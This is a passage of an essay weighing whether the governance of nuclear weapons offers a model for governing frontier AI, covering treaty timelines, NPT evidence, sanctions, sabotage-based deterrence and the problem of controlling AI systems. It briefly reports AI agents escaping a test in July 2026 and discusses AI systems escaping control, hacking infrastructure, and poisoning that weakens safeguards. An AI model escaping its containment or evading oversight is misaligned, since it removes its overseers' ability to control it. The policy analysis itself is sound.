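During those 43 months in the 1950s, the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew about fivefold. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about that much in nine months, a period as long as the one that followed the Cuban missile crisis.

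This is a comparison of scale, not a forecast. If the trend continued for as long as the NPT took, the length of tasks that models can do would double about 74 times, and they would be doing tasks that take a person longer than the age of the universe. Something will stop the growth before then. The power of nuclear weapons also grew quickly at first, increasing a thousandfold from the Hiroshima bomb to Castle Bravo, or doubling every ten months on average. But the largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet one in 1961, was only about three times as powerful as Bravo, because armed forces had little use for anything bigger. Nobody knows where AI's growth will level off, or whether it will do so before the systems become too dangerous to leave uncontrolled.

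Forecasts for the next year differ accordingly. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this timetable an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. If Christiano is right, a treaty negotiated as fast as the final stage of the test ban would come too late. Governments may have years if Naam is right, though perhaps fewer than the founders of the nuclear regime took.

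### Shortening the delay

AI negotiators could start from the IAEA's Statute, its model safeguards agreement and decades of experience with seals, inspectors and secrecy rules. The table of delays shows the limit on how much time this would save. Even if the NPT's negotiators had been able to copy a finished treaty on the day they began, it would still have come 20 years after Hiroshima. Existing models shorten the drafting, but they do little to persuade a reluctant government to negotiate.

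A crisis can do that, as the Cuban missile crisis did, but planning on one would be reckless. A crisis also helps most when negotiators already have a draft, so the people now designing chip registers and model treaties may be doing useful work even if no government is interested in their proposals yet.

Governments can also act without waiting for a treaty, as they did with the testing moratorium of 1958. In June 1963, before the Moscow talks, Kennedy declared that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not (State Department, *328. Editorial Note*). A government can make such a promise in a day, and it needs no inspectors if everyone can see a violation. But it is also easy to abandon, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

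Developers could also gain time by slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

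Others were less receptive. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Christiano has since gone further than Amodei, asking for a pause until AI is much safer and more secure (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There’s No Time*).

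A lasting slowdown would help a great deal. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, 43 months of negotiation would hold about five doublings instead of eleven, and the time horizon would grow about 40-fold instead of 1,700-fold. Halving the length of the talks would have the same effect. The pauses so far have been far too short to achieve this. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, about a ninth of one doubling. A company that pauses alone also lets its competitors catch up, which is why Amodei wants the industry to coordinate and, beyond that, countries to cooperate, but both would require rivals to agree.

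### Skill and luck

The world got through the two decades between Hiroshima and the treaty without a nuclear war, which may reassure people who think AI governance can develop at a similar pace. The leaders deserve some of the credit. Kennedy rejected an invasion that could have started a nuclear exchange, and Khrushchev gave way in public when he could have escalated. But neither controlled the submarine captain or the officers who shot down the U-2. Robert McNamara later said that luck had prevented nuclear war.

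The absence of nuclear war is, by itself, weak evidence about how dangerous the period was. About 20 years passed between the first Soviet test and the NPT's entry into force. If the risk of nuclear war was 1 percent in each of those years, the world had an 82 percent chance of avoiding one for the whole period. If the annual risk was 5 percent, the chance of avoiding war was still 36 percent. The absence of war is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

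The near misses are better evidence, and they point toward the higher figure. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy thought the odds of war during the Cuban crisis had been between one in three and one in two. Even at one in three, the 13 days of the crisis carried about as much risk as 20 years at 2 percent a year.

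## How much the nuclear agreements achieved

The nuclear rebuttal depends on international governance of nuclear technology having worked. Governments did reach agreements, and far fewer countries have the bomb than many people feared. But the bomb might have spread slowly even without the agreements, because many countries never wanted it and the United States pressed others to give it up.

### Kennedy's warning and McNamara's list

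In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that he saw "the possibility in the 1970's" of a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research organization CSIS, quotes the warning and notes that only five countries have since joined the four that had the bomb then. The nine today are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

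Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he had a reason to stress it because he wanted a test ban. The secret McNamara study behind his warning named countries, so it is easier to check. Asterisk lists the eight countries that McNamara thought might have nuclear weapons by 1973.

| Country on McNamara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Secretly built a bomb in 1967 |
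| India | Tested a nuclear device in 1974 |
| South Africa | Later built six warheads, then dismantled them |
| Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | Never built a bomb |

If all eight countries on the list had built a bomb, there would have been 12 nuclear-armed states in 1973 instead of six. The list left out Pakistan and North Korea, which built bombs later.

Other official forecasts also changed sharply. American intelligence analysts had expected one new nuclear power between 1966 and 1976, but in 1975, the year after India's test, they named ten candidates. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons since then. A wide gap between forecast and outcome may therefore mean only that the forecast was bad.

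The actual pace of proliferation is better evidence. Six countries followed the United States in building nuclear weapons in the 29 years to 1974, or about one every five years. Three have done so in the 52 years since, or about one every 17 years. The slowdown began soon after the NPT took effect, but by then the countries that most wanted a bomb may already have had one. But many more countries became able to build one during those 52 years, which should have sped up proliferation.

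### Members that never wanted a bomb

Governments choose whether to join the NPT, and those with no interest in nuclear weapons have the least reason to refuse. By joining, they give up nothing they wanted, get help with civilian technology and avoid criticism for staying out. Skeptics therefore argue that membership only reflects what countries already intended to do.

An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and that half of those 20 will start a weapons program whether or not they join the treaty. The other 80 countries all join, but only 4 of the 20 that want a bomb do.

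| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 84 | 16 |
| Countries that want a bomb | 4 | 16 |
| Weapons programs | 2 | 8 |
| Programs as a share of all countries | 2.4% | 50% |
| Programs as a share of countries that want a bomb | 50% | 50% |

In this example, non-members are about 21 times as likely as members to have a weapons program, even though the treaty has no effect. The last row shows the right answer, but researchers can calculate it only if they know which governments want a bomb, and those governments have good reason to hide their intentions.

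Some evidence of this sorting comes from regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, such as the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states eligible for such treaties. States were less likely to ratify if they had been in military conflicts or had nuclear resources, both of which might lead a state to seek a bomb. But states that expected a future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, so fear of attack does not always keep a country out.

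### Comparing similar countries

By 2016, researchers had done thirteen statistical studies of whether NPT membership was linked to the spread of nuclear weapons. Six found that members were less likely to seek or get the bomb, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, such studies disagree because few countries have ever built a bomb and governments keep their programs secret, so dating one or two programs differently can change the result.

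Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the sorting problem in a 2016 article that the same essay describes. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and used what is known about the country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT. They then paired similar cases in which one country had joined and the other hadn't, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

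A country's estimated chance of pursuing a nuclear weapon in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Among 100 similar countries, about seven would pursue a weapon in a given year if all were outside the treaty, compared with about one if all were inside.

The method can match countries only on what researchers can observe. Governments that decided against a bomb for reasons no dataset records were also more likely to join, so the estimate can overstate the treaty's effect. It can also understate the effect, since a government that wants a bomb may join to look innocent. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random. Because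 the estimated difference is sixfold, the treaty probably had some effect, even if it was much smaller than estimated.

The treaty could have had that effect without changing any government's mind when it signed. A government with no nuclear ambitions may join, and a later government may regret joining. The later government would have to expel inspectors or announce that it was leaving, and either step would alert countries that might try to stop it. Companies that run nuclear power stations may also press the government to comply, because they depend on foreign fuel and equipment.

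### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that American sanctions succeeded mostly by deterring governments from starting nuclear weapons programs. Their poor reputation comes from their failure to stop Pakistan and North Korea. From the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions believable, which gave governments that depended on American trade or aid a reason not to start a program. Those that started one anyway were mostly governments that sanctions could not hurt enough to deter.

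Suppose 20 governments are considering building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 15 of them, and the other five go ahead despite the sanctions that follow. Counting only the sanctions the United States imposed would show five failures and no successes, even though the threat deterred three-quarters of the governments. Simple comparisons therefore tend to make sanctions look less effective than they are, and the treaty more effective.

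Miller concludes that sanctions helped reduce the number of countries seeking the bomb by deterring new programs, though they did not halt programs already under way. In an ISSF roundtable on his later book on the subject, Julia MacDonald found his case for sanctions since the mid-1970s convincing. His argument cannot explain why some countries gave up seeking the bomb earlier, when the threat of sanctions was not yet credible.

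A threat of sanctions also works only if the target believes that complying will end the pressure. A government that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply. CNAS (2019) warned that Washington had repeatedly punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programs.

### Why South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden and South Africa stopped

South Korea and Taiwan both explored nuclear weapons after signing the NPT. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval says they gave up under intense American pressure. The United States offered continued protection and access to its markets, and threatened to end military support if they refused. Both relied on that support against a hostile neighbor, so losing it would probably have been more dangerous than going without a bomb. The promise and the threat are hard to separate because Washington could only threaten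 to withdraw protection it was already providing.

Sweden was one of the first countries to consider a bomb, along with Canada and Australia. It was neutral in the Cold War, so it had no alliance to lose by building one. The *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes its decision not to build one, like Switzerland's, to the high cost of a weapons program. But Sweden might have thought a bomb worth the money if West Germany had built one, and the NPT helped to keep West Germany non-nuclear. The treaty may therefore have influenced Sweden indirectly, though cost remains the simpler explanation.

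South Africa went furthest, building six warheads while outside the NPT and then dismantling them as apartheid was ending and the government's priorities at home and abroad were changing. It joined the treaty only afterwards, so membership cannot have caused it to disarm. Argentina and Brazil also changed course largely for domestic reasons, when new democratic governments chose to cooperate with each other.

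Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and gave them up in return for economic and security assistance. Russia later invaded Ukraine, which may make other governments less willing to accept a similar deal.

The treaty was not the main reason any of these countries decided against a bomb. It gave them a recognized way to commit to that decision and let others check that they were keeping to it. That matters between rivals such as Argentina and Brazil, because each could otherwise suspect that the other had only paused its program.

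### Outside the treaty

Asterisk names six countries that had weapons programs and stayed outside the treaty in its early years. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built nuclear weapons, while Argentina and Brazil did not.

Some governments inside the treaty also cheated. CSIS lists Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea as members that secretly worked toward a bomb. Only North Korea has built one. That success rate of one in five is much lower than the four in six among countries that stayed out, but those countries may have been more determined and more capable. Force also made a difference. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's later program.

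### North Korea and Iran

North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member of the NPT, and in the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found that its declarations were false. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. No other country has withdrawn. The treaty's defenders point out that no country has built a bomb while under its safeguards, which is true but makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because North Korea did part of the work as a member and then left to finish it. Inspectors gave other governments more than a decade of warning, but those governments did not use it well enough to stop the program.

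Iran stayed in the treaty. Outsiders knew little about its secret nuclear program until it was exposed in the early 2000s, and IAEA reports described it in detail from 2003. The United Nations imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. IAEA inspectors checked that it was keeping to the limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, an example of the problem CNAS described. Military strikes hit Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but governments still need inspectors to find out what happened to the nuclear material.

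Iran also exposed a weakness in the treaty's terms. Members may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a patient government can get very close to a bomb without breaking any rule. Asterisk suggests that Iran might already have succeeded if it had not begun weapons work too early. A stricter treaty would have banned national enrichment plants, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946, but many countries would have refused to join it.

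### How much depended on American power

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, LaRoche and Panda, two nuclear specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, argue that people who want to copy the nuclear order for AI view it too favorably. In many cases, they say, superpower pressure or cost restrained governments more than international institutions did. Countries that were determined to get a bomb and could withstand the pressure got one. The order was therefore always incomplete, and it relied on the nuclear powers to cooperate and sometimes to use force.

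Rinaldi (2026) goes further in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA*. He accepts that fewer countries have the bomb because nonproliferation became an American priority, but he attributes the most important successes to coercion by the United States and its allies. He concludes that nuclear nonproliferation is a poor model for AI unless the United States is prepared to go to war to keep other countries from getting frontier AI.

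This goes too far, since the United States got South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programs by threatening to withdraw its support, without going to war. But Rinaldi is right that somebody has to be able to make such threats. They worked best on allies that depended on the United States for their defense, and much less well on Pakistan and North Korea.

The essay's critics could reply that the institutions made coercion easier. Evidence from IAEA inspectors makes an accusation more believable, and a country that has promised not to build a bomb has more trouble justifying one. Few governments believed North Korea when it called the IAEA an American tool, because the agency had already worked with much of the world. CSIS concludes that without the treaty it would be easier to build a bomb and harder to stop anyone who tried.

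A statistical study by Kaplow (2015) supports part of this reply. He used the nuclear agreements each country had joined to estimate its attitude toward nonproliferation, and found that a country's pattern of memberships significantly affected how likely other states were to take costly action against it if it sought a bomb. In his view, those states use membership to judge whether pressure will change the country's behavior and how much harm will come from letting the violation continue. If he is right, treaties influence where governments apply coercion, so researchers cannot neatly divide the credit between the two.

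The regime also became stronger over time. Asterisk compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary but would not keep anyone out. The treaty had 46 members at first and 91 by 1975. Export rules and sanctions then made it harder to pursue a bomb, and security guarantees reduced the need for one. Nearly every country has now joined, and most governments see little value in nuclear weapons. That attitude may restrain them more than inspections do, though it is hard to say how much of it came from the treaty and how much from horror at the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

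American pressure alone is also a poor explanation for the treaty's later growth. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons and were not easy to coerce, joined in 1992.

### The arsenals in 2026

The agreements did much less to restrain countries that already had the bomb. Although the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate on disarmament, they still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. The two countries then made deep cuts, partly under treaties that limited their long-range weapons. The last of these treaties, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

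New START expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Trump wanted wider talks that would include China, which is building up its arsenal quickly. There is a case for wider talks, since a treaty between two countries cannot limit a third, but the old limits lapsed before any new talks had begun. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that as of September the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. He adds that all three countries are seeking to modernize their arsenals and deploy more long-range weapons.

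Trump has also threatened to resume nuclear testing. Panda told Rinaldi that other countries notice what the United States does with its nuclear weapons and often copy it. He was talking mainly about good examples, such as publishing the size of its stockpile, but other countries could copy an American test just as easily.

Nuclear governance has a much better record of limiting the number of nuclear-armed states than of limiting the size of their arsenals. The NPT therefore offers lessons for keeping frontier AI from spreading to more countries, but the closer precedent for limiting what the United States and China build for themselves is the arms control treaties, which took decades to produce large cuts and have now expired or collapsed.

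### Reached, helpful or enough

The rebuttal's third premise, that nuclear technology came under international governance, can mean three things. If it means only that rival states reached agreements, it is plainly true, and it is enough to refute anyone who says an obstacle those states faced makes agreement impossible.

The nuclear agreements probably helped. The matched comparison suggests this, and treaty members that tried to cheat had little success. Inspection also gave governments warnings they would otherwise have lacked. None of this evidence is conclusive. An AI agreement would need the same kind of backing from other countries, so its advocates should be able to say who will respond to a violation and what that country can threaten or offer.

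The agreements were not enough on their own to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Treaties did not disarm South Africa, keep North Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or stop India, Israel and Pakistan from building bombs. They relied throughout on American power and on the many governments that had little wish for a bomb.

How much a similar agreement on AI would help depends on how many failures the world can survive. Five more countries have acquired and kept nuclear weapons since Kennedy's warning, and none has used them in war. If the danger from AI also grows with the number of countries that have it, an agreement that stops most of them would be valuable. But if one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, an agreement that failed as often as the nuclear ones would only delay it.

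## Objections about AI that nuclear history answers weakly or not at all

Some objections to the nuclear comparison would stand even if AI know-how were secret, no company profited from AI and every expert agreed about its dangers. AI has so many ordinary uses that negotiators may find no clear way to separate what to ban from what to allow. A country with a large enough lead might see no reason to sign a treaty. An AI system might also do what its government had sincerely promised to prevent.

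### A line through a general-purpose technology

An AI Frontiers essay points out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. The essay compares AI with physics degrees, which also make it easier for a country to develop terrible weapons, but which nobody regulates as weapons.

AI is useful, and its harmful uses can also be hard to separate from its beneficial ones. A state that wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb has to process it further, and inspectors can watch for that. A model that finds a flaw in a program does the same work whether its user repairs the flaw or exploits it.

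The best reply is Röhrlich's point that governments had to negotiate the nuclear thresholds too, such as the 20 percent uranium-235 that separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. Below that level, a bomb would need an impractically large amount of uranium, but the amount doesn't change abruptly at 20 percent. The table shows the share of the separation work for weapons-grade uranium that a plant has already done at each enrichment level, assuming its waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

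| Enrichment | Significance | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Limit in the 2015 deal with Iran | 59% |
| 20% | Start of "highly enriched" | 89% |
| 60% | Highest level in Iran's known stockpile | 97% |
| 90% | Typical for weapons | 100% |

A state that enriches uranium to just under 20 percent has done almost nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade. Governments still agreed on 20 percent as the threshold, and the IAEA's detection goals depend on it.

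"Peaceful" nuclear explosions are an even closer parallel, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. The NPT's negotiators barred non-nuclear members from having any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, and left peaceful explosions to the nuclear powers. India, which had not signed, called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 for purposes such as creating underground gas storage. The 1996 test ban treaty prohibited all peaceful nuclear explosions.

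An AI agreement could similarly let a few approved developers hold the most dangerous models and sell access to them. But peaceful nuclear explosions were easy to give up because they turned out to be worth very little, and AI that can find flaws in software is probably worth much more.

### Iran at 60 percent

The dispute over Iran shows how long governments can argue over even a line they can measure. Article IV of the NPT protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy but doesn't mention enrichment. According to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry said in November 2026 that the treaty guarantees Iran's right to enrich. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment. Iran is willing to discuss the uranium it has enriched to 60 percent but not to send it abroad (Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear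 talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*).

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily but can no longer verify where the stockpile is (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two months later the United States and three European governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear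 sites*).

Still, nobody disputes what 60 percent enrichment means. If Iran readmitted inspectors, any competent laboratory could measure a sample of its uranium and get the same answer. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Officials can count the computing used to train it, but the same amount produces a more capable model each year. Tests measure abilities more directly, but the results depend on the tools and instructions testers give the model. The danger also depends on everyone else's defenses, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is less dangerous once their owners have fixed the flaws it can find.

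Röhrlich's argument therefore answers the claim that a general-purpose technology cannot have thresholds. It gives negotiators no unit in which to write one.

### A lead that might be decisive

The superpowers accepted limits on nuclear weapons partly because each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. A large lead in AI might leave only one side vulnerable.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what would happen if one state got far ahead in building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Wildeford and Delaney explain the reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* before criticizing it. The first country to have superintelligence could use it to build still better AI, strengthen its cyberattacks and defenses, and speed up its weapons research, until even a nuclear-armed rival could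 not resist. A government that expected this advantage would have little reason to accept limits, and its rival might want to attack before that happened.

AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence. Defense analyst Iskander Rehman, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, says AI could help locate submarines and mobile missiles, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. But he expects AI to help hide them too, and doubts that either side would keep a decisive advantage for long. He also notes that countries often take years or decades to make full use of a new general-purpose technology. Wildeford and Delaney think a rival might stay close behind or steal the leading model.

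However, a lead's length may be a poor guide to its importance. In a comment under the essay, a defender of *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a substitute for mutual vulnerability. Each government would refrain from seeking dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a range of escalating attacks, from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centers or chip factories.

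Wildeford and Delaney compare the proposal with seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly fails some and may fail the rest.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI improves gradually, and no single step clearly calls for an attack |
| Warning systems show missiles coming | A rival could hide a project, or outsiders could misjudge its abilities |
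| The victim knows who attacked | AI attackers could imitate another country's methods |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether the means of retaliation would survive |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | The rival can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere |
| Warheads do nothing by themselves | An AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand all this | Governments have not adopted the doctrine |

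The threat may also lack credibility. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare carry out its threatened sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hacking, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

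Critics also doubt that governments could monitor AI progress well enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says deterrence schemes assume that outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether computing, chips and data centers are good enough signs of that progress. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. Rehman expects no equivalent evidence when somebody first runs a superintelligence, and he thinks even its builders may recognize it only gradually.

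AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that the race to superintelligence creates a motive for conflict with or without this doctrine. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay adds that governments could deliberately keep their projects open to attack by concentrating their chips in a few unfortified places. The superpowers similarly agreed to limit their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles. But it is harder to ask the country that leads in AI to make itself vulnerable, because each superpower already had an arsenal that could survive an attack.

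### Agreements before parity

Not every nuclear agreement required mutual vulnerability. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union when the IAEA was founded, and was still well ahead in long-range missiles when the two countries signed the test ban.

However, neither agreement capped the superpowers' arsenals. The superpowers first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, the year of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The one serious attempt to control the bomb while only one country had it, the negotiation of 1946, failed.

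A large American lead in AI would therefore not rule out an agency like the early IAEA. But there is no nuclear precedent for a treaty that limits the leading country's own systems while it is far ahead. It is uncertain whether any country has such a lead in AI, and governments have no equivalent of a warhead count to settle the question.

### What a government can promise

A treaty is a promise about what a government and the people under its authority will do. This works for nuclear weapons because a warhead stays where it is until somebody uses it. In Rehman's words, nuclear security "ultimately boils down to controlling people", whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. In an essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, calls superintelligence the ultimate principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone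 who acts on your behalf to pursue your aims instead of their own.

Gibbons compares who commands nuclear weapons with who commands AI. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, but Congress can impeach a president, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions of people, but voters did not choose them, and they answer to investors. Gibbons wants regulation to supply the missing checks. Such regulation would make these executives more accountable, but it would not ensure that AI systems carried out their orders.

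Nuclear powers have had trouble with control too, as when Soviet officers shot down the U-2 over Cuba in 1962 without Moscow's approval. Earlier that year, Kennedy had ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set them off without a code from higher up. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, and to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk war.

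The 1971 agreement is a useful precedent because it covered events that neither government wanted and required no inspectors. The United States and China could likewise promise to contain their AI systems, and use their planned incident channel to warn each other when one escapes. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, draws on nuclear policy to argue for keeping humans accountable for AI.

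Governments have also made promises about AI in nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) treats the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi as a sign of growing international consensus. Russia's position is less clear. According to Rehman, it has reportedly kept Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing on launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. But even Perimeter either works as designed or fails in ways that engineers can trace.

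### Where the locks stop working

A lock on a bomb only has to stop people, while controls on an AI agent may also have to stop the agent itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents looked for a way out of their test and found one. In her War on the Rocks article, Gibbons concludes that "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control, appears much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. Armed forces keep warheads under guard and in their custody, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many customers as possible.

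Governments can also warn each other only about problems that somebody has noticed. A nuclear explosion is hard to miss, but an AI system might misbehave for weeks without its owner's knowledge. The owner's government would then have nothing to report, and could truthfully deny responsibility to a neighbor whose computers were under attack.

Threatening to punish the government would not help developers control an AI system if nobody knew how, and the threat might have no effect on the system itself.

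Miotti responds by proposing a ban on developing superintelligence. A government cannot guarantee how such a system would behave, but it can promise not to build one, and treaties have long contained promises of that kind. Miotti thinks others could check that the promise is kept by tracking chips and data centers, and notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one data center in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti warns that such monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

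This is the best reply to the problem of control, but it faces the other two objections. Before anyone had built superintelligence, negotiators would have to define it in terms inspectors could apply. The leading country would also have to give up what it might regard as a decisive advantage.

### When every chip is accounted for

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a developer declares 20,000 chips that each do 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The developer trains a model on them for 100 days, using about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is within the limit. Inspectors find every chip where it should be. Later, while doing permitted security work, the model hacks a foreign power company.

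The developer's country has complied with the treaty, because the treaty counts chips, and chip counts do not show how the resulting model behaves. The treaty would also need rules on testing and containment, and those rules would require a way to measure a model's danger, which does not yet exist.

Deterrence by sabotage could make the control problem worse. Rehman warns that corrupted data might damage the safeguards that keep an AI system to its owner's aims. A state that poisoned a rival's model to slow it down could therefore make the rival more likely to lose control of it. A government might also mistake an attack by a runaway system for sabotage ordered by another state, and retaliate against a country that had not attacked anyone.

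In one respect, though, the danger of losing control makes agreement easier. Wildeford and Delaney warn of a catastrophe for everyone, including the country that built the system. If both governments believed this, the leader would see itself as being as vulnerable as its rival and would have a reason to accept limits even without parity. But superintelligence has not yet caused a disaster that demonstrates its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons, so both governments would have to be persuaded by arguments and smaller incidents. A government that trusted its own engineers to stay in control might still prefer to race.
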